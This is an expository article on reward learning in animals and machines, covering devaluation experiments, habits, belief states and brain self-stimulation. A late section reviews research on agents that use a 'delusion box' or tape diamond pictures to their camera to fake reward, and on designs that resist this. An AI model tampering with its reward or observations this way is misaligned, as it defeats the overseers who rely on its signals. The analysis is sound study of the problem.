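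As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment with animals, so the curves are predictions. In related experiments, animals lick one substance while a tube delivers another to the stomach. The results suggest that what reaches the gut largely determines how much animals go on to consume. One study found that sugar and the sweetener sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens. The theory would predict this if sweetness contributes to the error before digestion does.

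One difficulty is that the hint has to last until digestion produces its effects, and the brain must then link those effects to the right food. Animals that eat two kinds of pellet less than two minutes apart can confuse which one had which effect. Fructose poses another difficulty. It tastes very sweet and provides energy, but apparently produces little of the gut signal that drives "wanting".

In Dayan's simulations, each taste gives a fixed hint. Salt would need a hint that depends on the body's state, because the same solution disgusts a rat with enough sodium and pleases one that has too little. Even then, the theory would explain why the rats enjoyed the salt when they tasted it, but not why they approached the lever beforehand. The hint's value would still have to pass back to the lever through TD errors, which takes experience the rats hadn't yet had.

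## Stored values and planning when an outcome loses its worth

In the salt experiment, the salt followed the lever regardless of what the rats did. But when a rat has to press a lever to get food, it might press because it expects and wants the food, or only because pressing has been rewarded before. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, distinguished these possibilities by making rats dislike the food and then testing whether they still pressed the lever.

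In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe an experiment in which researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. The researchers then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by pairing that food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The experimental group became averse to the food they had worked for, and the control group to the free food.

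The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced food. Rats pressed less if their aversion was to the food they had worked for than if it was to the free food. Both groups had learned to avoid a food, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have known which food the lever had produced.

The test has to leave out the food because even a model-free rat would learn to press less if pressing kept producing the devalued pellets. Suppose a rat has a cached value of 1 for pressing, the pellet is now worth −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. If a press brings nothing, the error is −1 and the value falls to 0.9, as it would for a rat that still liked the pellets. If a press brings a pellet, the error is −2 and the value falls to 0.8, while the value for a rat that still liked the pellets would stay at 1.

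*Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that behaved this way. When pressing produced no pellets, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as those without one. Once pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. They had already stopped eating the pellets, so they disliked them all along, but this didn't affect their pressing until a press brought one.

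### How training changes the result

Moderately trained rats usually press less after devaluation, whereas extensively trained rats often keep pressing. Psychologists call the first kind of pressing goal-directed and the second habitual.

A rat that keeps pressing the lever after the food loses its worth may no longer want the food, and may refuse it if it arrives. The pressing shows only that the food's present worth isn't controlling the action. A cached value would explain this, but the rat could also have learned to press whenever it sees the lever, without any value being involved.

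Dickinson argued in 1985 that an action becomes habitual when the animal no longer experiences a link between how much it presses and how much food it gets. The number of presses may not itself cause the habit. Early in training, a rat presses at varying rates and can see the effect on its food. Later it presses steadily, so it no longer sees how slowing down would affect its food. Consistent with this, even brief training can produce a habit if pressing faster brings little extra food.

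Goal-directed rats may also have to taste the food again to discover that they now dislike it. Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats to press for sucrose in a single session and then made them ill once. The rats later pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. But Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a devalued food even without tasting it again.

Balleine and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how close the action is to the reward. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments, the rats had to press the lever and then push a panel to reach the sucrose, while Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half the rats received the injection immediately after a session with sucrose, and half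 received it six hours later, too late to give them an aversion. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again made them perform the first action less but did not affect the second.

Planning therefore doesn't guarantee that an animal acts on an outcome's current value. A rat might correctly predict that pressing a lever leads to sucrose, but then use a value for sucrose that it stored before it became ill. That stored value can be out of date in much the same way as a cached value for the action.

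### When each controller takes charge

If a brain can both plan and use stored values, it needs some way to choose between them when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. They call planning "tree search" and the use of stored values "caching".

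Early in training, a planner does better because it makes better use of limited experience. As soon as it learns that the food tray contains food, it can recalculate the value of every action that leads there. A TD learner has to pass the value back step by step over repeated trials. But each extra step of planning takes time and memory and can introduce mistakes. Looking up a cached value requires no search, so the cached value can become the more reliable estimate after enough training.

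Both controllers give less weight to old experience because the world may have changed since then. This limits how much they can improve, so some uncertainty always remains.

In an invented example of the theory, each step of search adds 2 to the uncertainty. Pressing the lever is two steps from eating, and going to the food tray is one.

| Action and training | Planner, from limited experience | Planner, from search | Planner, total | Cached value | In charge |
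|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early | 10 | 4 | 14 | 30 | Planner |
| Lever, late | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Cached value |
| Food tray, late | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Planner |
| Lever, late, with two actions for two foods | 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 | Planner |

The last row differs from the second because a rat that divides its time between two actions has less recent experience of each. Extensively trained rats remain sensitive to devaluation in tasks with two actions and two foods. They also seem to remain sensitive when going to the food tray, but the evidence is weaker. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled the control rats with two groups that had brain damage.

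Experiments on brain damage suggest that the two controllers are at least partly separate. Rats that have lost the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in habits, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes pressing insensitive to devaluation even after only moderate training. Each controller can apparently take over when the other is impaired.

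On this theory, both controllers select actions to obtain the same rewards, and caching is sometimes the more accurate method, so habits aren't irrational impulses that interfere with good judgement. The simulations reproduced the pattern of results from rats, but this is limited support because Daw and colleagues designed the theory to explain that pattern and didn't attempt a close numerical fit.

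The theory offers another explanation of why tasting devalued sucrose matters. The taste may make the planner's estimate of the outcome's value more certain, which allows the planner to take over control of behavior from the cache. If so, rats whose caching system has been disabled shouldn't need the taste. Balleine and Dickinson's account predicts that they still would, because the planner itself has to learn the new value.

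### A task with common and rare transitions

Researchers can also separate planning from caching without making an outcome less attractive. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) did this in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, using a game in which people made two choices on each trial.

Players first chose between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. Each character led to one of two coloured screens, here called pink and blue. A led to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, and B had the reverse chances. Each screen offered two more options, each with its own chance of winning money. The chances of winning changed slowly throughout the game, so players had to keep learning, but the chances of reaching each screen stayed fixed.

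Suppose a player chooses A, lands on the blue screen by a rare transition, picks an option there and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a win. A model-based player becomes more likely to switch to B, because the win raised the value of that option on the blue screen and B leads there more often.

To calculate the difference, suppose every option starts with a value of 0.5, a win is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and there is no discounting. After the win, the chosen blue option has a value of 0.75, and the best pink option still has a value of 0.5. The model-based player uses these numbers to value A and B:

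value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A model-free player who learns directly from the final reward raises A's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B's at 0.5. If A had led to pink, as it usually does, both players would now favour A.

| Win after choosing A | Model-free: A | Model-free: B | Model-based: A | Model-based: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, to pink | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.575 |
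| Rare transition, to blue | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.675 |

Seventeen people played about 200 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. They were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win (p < 0.00000001), as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), which a model-free learner would ignore. In the model that best fitted the choices, the typical player gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based values.

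With these weights, a player in the worked example would value A at 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.39 × 0.575, or about 0.68, and B at about 0.57. This player would still favour A after a rare win, but less strongly than a purely model-free player. These weights are averages for this task, and individual players varied. A planner who misunderstood the game could also look model-free. For example, someone who thought A was a lucky character would choose it again after any win.

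Brain scans of the players showed that activity in the ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although the researchers had expected it to follow model-free prediction errors alone. Players whose choices were more model-based also tended to have more model-based activity there, but this relationship explained only 28% of the variation between people. Like the dopamine responses to inferred value in rats, this suggests that the brain can calculate something like a TD error from values worked out by planning. Daw and colleagues see the result as evidence against a completely separate model-free system.

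### Trying to produce habits in people

The two-step game doesn't show whether long practice turns planned actions into habits, but a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues seemed to show that it does. People learned to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Those trained for one day pressed less for that snack, while those trained for three days kept pressing.

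Other researchers have had difficulty repeating this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits by extra training, including two with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal, and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the shocks to one wrist and told the students so. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep making the now pointless response.

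Thirty-three trials isn't much practice compared with a daily routine. But two later research groups, one working at several sites, also failed to repeat Tricomi's result. They sorted participants by behaviour and found that, even with one day of training, most hadn't changed their pressing after devaluation. They suggested that the task produces habits so quickly that two more days make no difference.

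*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers the simpler explanation that many participants still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it straight away, so they might have been saving it for later, or pressing because they were bored. To make the devaluation more complete, the researchers used money instead of snacks and made one outcome cost participants money. Among 107 people, three days of training produced no more habit-like pressing than one day, and most people stopped pressing for that outcome once it cost them money.

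The devaluation tended to have worked less well for the people who kept pressing, some of whom had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found a similar relationship in an unplanned reanalysis of the two earlier data sets. Their explanation also fits *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review by Eder and Dignath (2019), which found that cues continue to prompt people to act after weak devaluation, such as a large meal, but much less after stronger devaluation.

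A different test of habit, in which a response that used to produce a reward now prevents it, also failed to detect habits in humans (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

People may form habits but override them when they have time to think. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), participants switched between two sets of learned responses. Those who had practised one set extensively favoured it more than those who had practised it moderately, but mainly when they responded within about a second. After two and a half to three seconds, the difference had largely disappeared. This is better evidence that practice forms human habits, but it doesn't show that those habits contain stored values.

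### Habits without value

*Habits without values* (2019), by Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, argues that habits come from repetition alone. In their model, each action has a habit strength, H, for a given situation. Whenever the animal performs the action there, its strength rises:

H ← H + α × (1 − H)

and the strengths of the other actions fall. The equation contains no reward. Food matters only because it gives the animal a reason to repeat the action. If α is 0.05 and the strength starts at 0, it reaches about 0.40 after ten repetitions in a row and about 0.92 after fifty. Making the animal dislike the food changes none of these numbers.

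*Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* contrasts two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago, the law of effect, by which reward strengthens actions, and the law of exercise, by which people repeat what they have done before regardless of reward. The model-free account that *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes instead treats a habit as an association between an action and its long-run value.

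If habits store value, then of two actions practised equally often, the better-rewarded one should become the stronger habit. If habits come from repetition, the two should be equally strong. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, varied how often people performed responses independently of their value. Responses chosen more often during training became stronger habits in the later test. This kind of habit had little relation to the usual measures based on value, which suggests that researchers may have been using "habit" to mean two different things.

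If Miller and his colleagues are right, a rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes is poor evidence that pressing has acquired value. The same would apply to people who continue a routine after its original purpose has gone, since they might do it without wanting to.

But repetition can't explain the results of the earlier new-response test, because the rat has no old habit of pressing to repeat. The food cue must either have some value to the rat or lead it to expect something valuable. An animal's learning a new action for a cue is therefore better evidence of learned value than its persistence in an old one.

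### Storing where an action leads

A learner can also store part of the work of planning. The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps a record of the states that usually follow the present one, separately from how rewarding they are. For a present state s and any other state j, M(s, j) is the number of future visits to j that the learner expects, with later visits discounted. If R(j) is the reward for entering j, then

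V(s) = the sum of M(s, j) × R(j) over all states j

The learner can acquire M with a version of the TD rule. For each state j, the error on moving from s to s′ is

error = visit + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

where "visit" is 1 if s′ is the state j and 0 otherwise. The rule has the same form as before, but it passes back expected visits where ordinary TD learning passes back value.

Suppose a rat always runs from a starting box through a corridor to a room with food, and γ is 0.9. From the starting box, it expects 1 visit to the corridor and 0.9 discounted visits to the food room. If the food is worth 1 and the corridor is worth nothing, the starting box has a value of 0.9. If illness then lowers the food's worth to −1 and the rat learns this, the starting box's value immediately becomes −0.9. A rat with only a cached value for the starting box would still value it at 0.9, while a planner would get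 −0.9 by working through the route again.

The method does worse when the route changes. Suppose an experimenter puts the rat straight into the corridor, which now leads to an empty room. The rat learns that the corridor no longer leads to food, but its record for the starting box still contains 0.9 visits to the food room. A planner could immediately combine the new fact with the knowledge that the starting box leads to the corridor, but the simple successor representation doesn't update the starting box's record until the rat runs from there again.

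*Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an essay by a researcher who helped develop the Reward Bases model, explains why an animal might need such a model. Appetites change throughout the day, and retraining a simple model-free system each time would be too slow. Mammals may solve this problem by planning, but insects also adjust their behaviour to their needs, and they have no cortex. The essay proposes that insects use a model-free method that allows quick changes, such as Reward Bases, which needs less memory than a successor representation but is less flexible.

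The argument isn't conclusive, because a simple learner can also store a separate value for each appetite, as Wolfe's chimpanzees may have done with their chips. But these stored values wouldn't help with an appetite the learner had never had.

### Choosing a goal by habit

Besides competing to control actions, stored value and planning could also work together, with stored value used to select a goal and planning used to find a way to reach it. Fiery Cushman and Adam Morris tested this idea in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015).

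In a simplified version of their game, actions A and C usually lead to a blue screen, and B and D usually lead to a red one. All four have the same small chance of leading to a green screen. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on green and wins. The next trial offers only C and D. A cached value for A doesn't help the player choose between them, and a planner has no reason to prefer either, because both are equally likely to lead to green. But if the player chose A to reach blue, the win may have raised the stored value of blue as a goal. The player should then prefer C, which also usually leads to blue.

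Cushman and Morris found that people tended to choose the action that led to the same goal. The reward had strengthened a goal that hadn't produced it, and the players then used their knowledge of the game to pursue that goal by a new route. An observer who saw only the second choice might mistake it for pure planning.

Daw and colleagues had suggested a related combination in 2005. Searching every possible future takes too long, so a planner can look a few steps ahead and use a cached value for the state it reaches, much as Samuel's checkers program scored the positions it expected later in the game. They proposed that this might explain why, in the new-response test, rats learned to press a lever for a food cue even after the food had come to make them ill. A rat could work out that the lever produces the cue and then rely on the cue's stored value without considering the food.

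A learner that relies on cached values pursues whatever states or actions came before reward. A planner pursues whatever outcomes it scores highly. These could include sucrose, a cue with a cached value, or the planner's own reward signal, if it can predict and score that signal. When a planner uses a cached value to score the end of a plan, it can find new ways to reach something that no longer leads to anything it wants.

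## Whether value attaches to the world or to the learner's representation of it

A learner assigns values to its own description of its situation, whether it stores those values or works them out by planning. The learner can't always tell what that situation is from what it sees and hears alone. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, give the example of waking up at the weekend. The world looks the same as on a weekday, but people behave differently because they know what day it is, not because they have relearned the value of going to work.

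A learner in this position can keep a *belief state*, which is a probability for each situation it might be in. The value of a belief state is the average value of those situations, weighted by their probabilities:

V(b) = the sum of b(s) × w(s) over all situations s

Here b(s) is the probability the learner gives to being in situation s, and w(s) is the value it has learned for s. If an animal thinks it has an 80% chance of being somewhere worth 1 and a 20% chance of being somewhere worth 0, its present value is 0.8. Each prediction error corrects every w(s) in proportion to b(s), so the value of the situation the animal thought most likely changes most.

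### One odour, two tasks

Starkweather, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine reward prediction errors reflect hidden-state inference across time*, compared two tasks in which a reward followed an odour after a delay that varied from trial to trial. The tasks differed only in how often the reward came, which was on every trial in one and on 90% of trials in the other.

When the reward was certain, dopamine neurons responded less to it the later it arrived, but when it came on only 90% of trials, they responded more the later it arrived.

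An animal that is still waiting in the first task knows that the reward is certain and must come soon. In the second task, every moment without a reward is also evidence that this is an unrewarded trial. Suppose the reward is worth 1, a trial without one is worth 0, and there is no discounting. The table shows how the animal's belief should change in the second task as it waits.

| Share of rewarded trials in which the reward would have come by now | Belief that a reward is still coming | Error if the reward now arrives |
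|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Nine tenths | 0.47 | 0.53 |

For the second row, 90% of trials are rewarded and half of those are still possible, which gives 0.45, so the belief is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10). The table leaves out the rise in the reward's value as the animal waits and the reward gets closer. In the first task, the belief stays at 1, so only this effect remains and the error shrinks.

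Late rewards might also surprise an animal because it has lost track of time. Starkweather, Gershman and Uchida (2018), in *Medial prefrontal cortex shapes dopamine reward prediction errors under state uncertainty*, repeated the result in mice and included a second odour whose reward always came after 2.8 seconds. Dopamine neurons responded less to those rewards than to rewards that came 2.8 seconds after the variable odour, so poor timing can't be the whole explanation.

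They also silenced neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In the 90% task, the dopamine response to the reward then no longer grew with the delay, but in the certain task silencing made no difference. This suggests that the dopamine system gets its information about the hidden situation partly from the prefrontal cortex. But the mice's anticipatory licking didn't change, perhaps because the researchers had silenced neurons on only one side of the brain. The experiment therefore shows that silencing changed the dopamine error, but not that it changed what the mice expected or wanted.

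### Small drops and big drops

In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, Babayan, Uchida and Gershman (2018) gave eleven mice drops of sugar water in blocks of five, either all small (1 microlitre) or all big (10 microlitres). The same odour came before every drop and the same tone marked the start of every block, so a mouse could tell which kind of block it was in only from the first drop.

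After thousands of trials, the researchers added a few blocks with drops of 2, 4, 6 or 8 microlitres. A learner with a single state for the odour would expect an average drop, so its error should rise steadily with the size of the drop. A mouse that believes there are two kinds of block should take 4 microlitres as a sign of a small block, so the next 4 microlitres should be more than it expects. It should take 8 microlitres as a sign of a big block, so the next 8 should be less than it expects.

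We can calculate the errors on a scale where a 1-microlitre drop is 0 and a 10-microlitre drop is 1. If we assume that the mouse starts a block believing that each kind of block is equally likely, and that it perceives drop size with a noise variance of 0.1 on this scale, Bayes' rule gives its belief after the first drop.

| Drop (microlitres) | Size on the 0–1 scale | Belief in a big block | Error on the second drop | Error with one state worth 0.5 |
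|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.94 | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

A single-state learner that learned quickly from the first drop would have smaller errors on the second, but they would still rise steadily.

On the first trial of a block, the dopamine response rose with the size of the drop, so the neurons could distinguish the new sizes. On the second trial it no longer rose steadily, and of the models tested, only those with belief states reproduced this pattern. The paper is inconsistent about which intermediate drops produced the larger dopamine responses, so the licking is a clearer guide to the direction of the change. From the second trial to the third, mice licked more in anticipation of the smaller intermediate drops and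 less for the bigger ones, as the table would predict.

The belief-state model also predicted the licking better than the single-state model (p = 0.032), although the researchers had fitted both models only to the dopamine responses. It didn't predict the dopamine response to the odour significantly better.

### Inference or a good memory

Both experiments show that value depends on more than the odour, but they are weaker evidence that the mice inferred anything. A mouse could store one value for "the odour, when the last drop was small" and another for "the odour, when the last drop was big", and treat a 4-microlitre drop as similar to a small one. In the timing experiment, it could store a separate value for each moment after the odour at which no reward has yet come. Ordinary TD learning would then make those values fall with time in the 90% task and rise in the task where reward is certain.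 A belief state is a summary of what the animal has seen and done, so a learner that remembers enough of its history can always imitate one.

Inference is harder to imitate when the animal's beliefs should change the value of something it hasn't just tried. In a two-armed bandit task, an animal chooses between two options, and the better one occasionally switches without warning. If one option stops yielding reward, an animal that understands the task should immediately value the other more. A learner that stores a value for each option changes only the value of the one it chose. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that this kind of inference strongly and consistently influences dopamine in mice. A 2025 study of a similar task, *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, found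 that models with belief states fitted both the choices and the dopamine better than the alternatives.

*Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty* (Gershman, 2017) explains some inferred values without assuming hidden situations. In its model, a learner tracks its uncertainty about each cue's value and which values tend to go together. If sound A has regularly come before sound B, then learning that B brings food also raises the value of A. This fits the dopamine response to A that Sadacca and colleagues recorded after sensory preconditioning. But if A gains value this way, it is odd that rats wouldn't press a lever to hear such a sound.

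Dopamine doesn't seem to account for all the effects of hidden-state inference. In Blanco-Pozo's study, mice did a simpler version of the game with the pink and blue screens, with a choice only at the first step. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's later choices, but activating or inhibiting their dopamine neurons did not. The mice apparently used the reward to infer which situation they were in, and acted on that. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024) found that rats' learning rate in another task with hidden states depended on their uncertainty, but dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens didn't vary with that rate. A reward can therefore change what an animal does next without adding to the stored value of anything.

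### Three things that could have value

An animal that works for a cue might value any of three things:

- the *sensory features* of the cue, such as its smell, sound or shape
- the *inferred state of the world*, such as food being on its way
- the *experience of reward* that follows, whatever is going on in the world

These normally occur together, which is why ordinary behaviour seldom separates them.

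One could argue that learners must want their own representations, because value in the equation above is a function of b, and b is a pattern of activity in the learner's brain. By this reasoning, a mouse with a belief state wants to have a certain belief and only appears to want sugar water.

Every value function takes a representation as its input, because a learner has no other way to take the world into account. This would be true even of a learner that cared only about the world, so it doesn't show that value attaches to the representation. Similarly, a hiker who uses a map to choose a destination wants to reach the place the map shows.

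Whether value attaches to the world or to the learner's representation of it depends partly on which changes in the world would change the representation. In Babayan's mice, the representation tracked the kind of block, at least roughly. The answer also depends on what the learner would do if it could change the representation without changing the world, which the mice never had the chance to do.

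### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau described four idealised agents that plan ahead with unlimited computing power and learn how their environment works. Each agent's environment contains a *delusion box*, a device that lets the agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | Does it use the box? |
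|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to show itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes, to show itself the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

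The agent will try to use the box only if it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and suppose the largest possible reward per step is 1. If the agent tries to use the box, it can expect at least P per step. If it doesn't, it can expect at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward it would get by acting normally in a world that has a box. Trying to use the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r̄). An agent that normally gets 0.5 per step will try to use the box by the time it is 67% sure that there is one, while an agent that normally gets 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

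The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence, because its reward halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking it takes two, the threshold is 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4%.

None of these agents is mistaken about what it is doing. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else, which Ring and Orseau contrast with human drug use. It can correctly infer that the outside world hasn't improved, but its objective contains no term for it. So an agent may infer the hidden state of the world perfectly and still choose a fake reward. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly avoids the box because it can't learn anything from observations it wrote itself.

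A model-free TD learner would behave differently at first. It doesn't plan, so it would have no reason to approach a box it had never used. But if it happened to enter the box and received a reward signal of 1 on every step there, the value of being in the box would climb towards 10 (with γ = 0.9), and the learner would tend to go back.

### Agents that decline it

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent needn't score its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight but which he believes are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, and he judges this from his model of the world. A film of happy dogs wouldn't change his judgment, because he knows films are make-believe.

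Hibbard designed a simple agent along these lines. Its world has three hidden yes-or-no variables that change according to a rule, except that one of them breaks the rule 1% of the time. The agent observes two of the variables and scores 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations, but it then couldn't see when the rule had been broken, and its guesses about the third variable would get worse. The agent's model predicts this, so it doesn't overwrite them.

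The agent refuses only while it needs the information. Hibbard notes that if the world followed a rule exactly, an agent that had learned the rule would place no extra value on continuing to observe. The designer also has to specify what the agent should care about before it has learned a model, for instance "John Smith is healthy", and hope that something in the learned model matches. Hibbard demonstrates the method with examples but doesn't prove that it works for agents in general.

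*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar problem. An agent earns reward for each diamond it sees in a goal area, but it can also tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward depends on the latest image, the best policy is to cover the lens with these pictures and walk to the goal. If the reward instead depends on the agent's belief about where the diamonds are, the pictures need not increase it. The agent's first observations were accurate and it can later remove the pictures, so its model can predict future observations better by keeping track of the real diamonds.

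This solution works only if the reward function matches the way the agent encodes its beliefs. One version of the agent might represent 90% confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function stayed the same, the agent would start pursuing the opposite of its earlier goal, although nothing in the world had changed. A brain that attached values to inferred states would face a similar problem whenever learning changed how it represented those states.

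Hibbard's agent scores its history, which includes switching on the device, so it can't fool itself about having done so. If the device also erased that memory, an agent that scored futures by what it would then believe would accept it, while an agent that scored them by what it now predicts will be true would still decline.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick posed almost exactly this choice in 1974 with his *experience machine*, which can give a person any experience, such as writing a great poem or loving someone and being loved in return. In his 1989 version, the person would stay in the machine for life and wouldn't remember entering it. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Those who refuse for the reason he had in mind want some things to be true, not merely to seem true.

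Philosophers have mostly used Nozick's experience machine to argue against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. That argument needs a further step from what people want to what is good for them. People's answers are more direct evidence of what they value, and most people refuse the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84% refused Nozick's original offer in one study and 71% refused a shorter version in another.

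The first of those studies, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014), also found that about a third of the people who refused had ignored the terms of the offer, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Others may be picturing something sinister. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* suggests another reason, that people may find it hard to abandon responsibility for those they love. Nozick had tried to remove that reason by supposing that everyone else could use a machine too.

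People may also just prefer the life they have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, told students that they were already in a machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. He concluded that a bias towards the status quo explains why people usually refuse to enter one. If so, their refusals are poor evidence that they value contact with reality. But his question has its own confounds, since someone may stay in the machine for relationships that feel real.

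Weijers tried to remove several of these influences at once by having people choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and by cutting other distracting details.

Together these changes moved the answers by 40 percentage points, which would leave fewer than half preferring reality. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018), who ran the study with the 71% refusal rate, compared the machine with less disruptive offers, such as a pill that produces experiences.

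Some hedonists argue that even an honest refusal serves pleasure, because the thought of entering the machine is distressing now. That could be true of some people, but it concerns what causes the choice. A person can be distressed by the thought of abandoning their children because they care about the children.

The studies suggest that many people turn down a perfect fake when they understand that it is fake, that a substantial minority accept it, and that the proportions depend heavily on how the experimenter describes the choice.

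### Telling the three apart in an animal

An experimenter cannot describe the experience machine to a rat, so they would have to distinguish the three objects of value by observing what the rat works for.

| What has value | A familiar cue now means no food | Signs of food that the animal knows are fake | The experience of reward without the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory features | Still works for the cue | Works for them | No reason to work for it |
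| Inferred state of the world | Stops | Declines them | Declines it |
| Experience of reward | Stops | Declines them | Works for it |

The evidence that value attaches to a stimulus's features is mixed. Pigeons that kept pecking a lit key even when pecking lost them their food behaved as though the light's features had value. Rats that had avoided a salt lever did not behave this way, because they gnawed it as soon as they needed salt, though it looked and sounded the same as before. The same brain may well contain both values attached to features and values that depend on the learner's representation of the world.

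For the second column, an experimenter could give rats two levers. One would silently send food to the cage where the rat will later be, and the other would only play the sound of food arriving. The experimenter would first have to show that the rats knew the difference, for example because they searched for food after pressing one lever and not the other. Otherwise a rat that pressed for the sound might have been fooled. The test would also have to allow for outdated cached values. If a rat pressed for the sound a few times and then gave up, that would show slow learning. It would have to keep pressing while knowing that the sound brought no food to show that it valued the sound.

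The third column is the hardest to test. A rat that chooses the silent lever will eventually eat the food, so it might be working for the food or for the experience of eating it. To separate these, the experimenter would need to offer a rat the experience without the food and show that the rat knew there was no food, or find an outcome that the rat would work for but never experience. The second option may be impossible with a simple TD learner, because such a learner can't learn a value for an outcome that never affects its reward signal, even indirectly through a cue.

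## Direct brain stimulation and drugs as reward

An experimenter can give an animal a reward signal without food by stimulating its brain. James Olds came across this effect while shocking a rat through a brain electrode as it explored an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

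In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats deliver the shocks themselves. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* reports that the rats repeatedly pressed a lever for a brief pulse to the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. They pressed about as fast as they would for natural rewards.

The rate depended heavily on where the electrode was. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gives these figures.

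| Electrode site | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | Up to 7,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | About 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | About 3,000 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Anterior forebrain | About 200 |
| Any site, with no current | 4 to 40, by chance |

In a roughly random sample of 76 brain sites, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11. Stimulation at the other 29 had no clear effect.

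Olds also measured how much pain the rats would tolerate for stimulation. A rat got three pulses at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at another. Well-fed rats crossed for brain stimulation at shock levels that stopped hungry rats from crossing for food. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again. But rats with electrodes further forward seemed to become satiated. One that pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session pressed only about 1,000 times when it had a whole day.

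### Pressing for light

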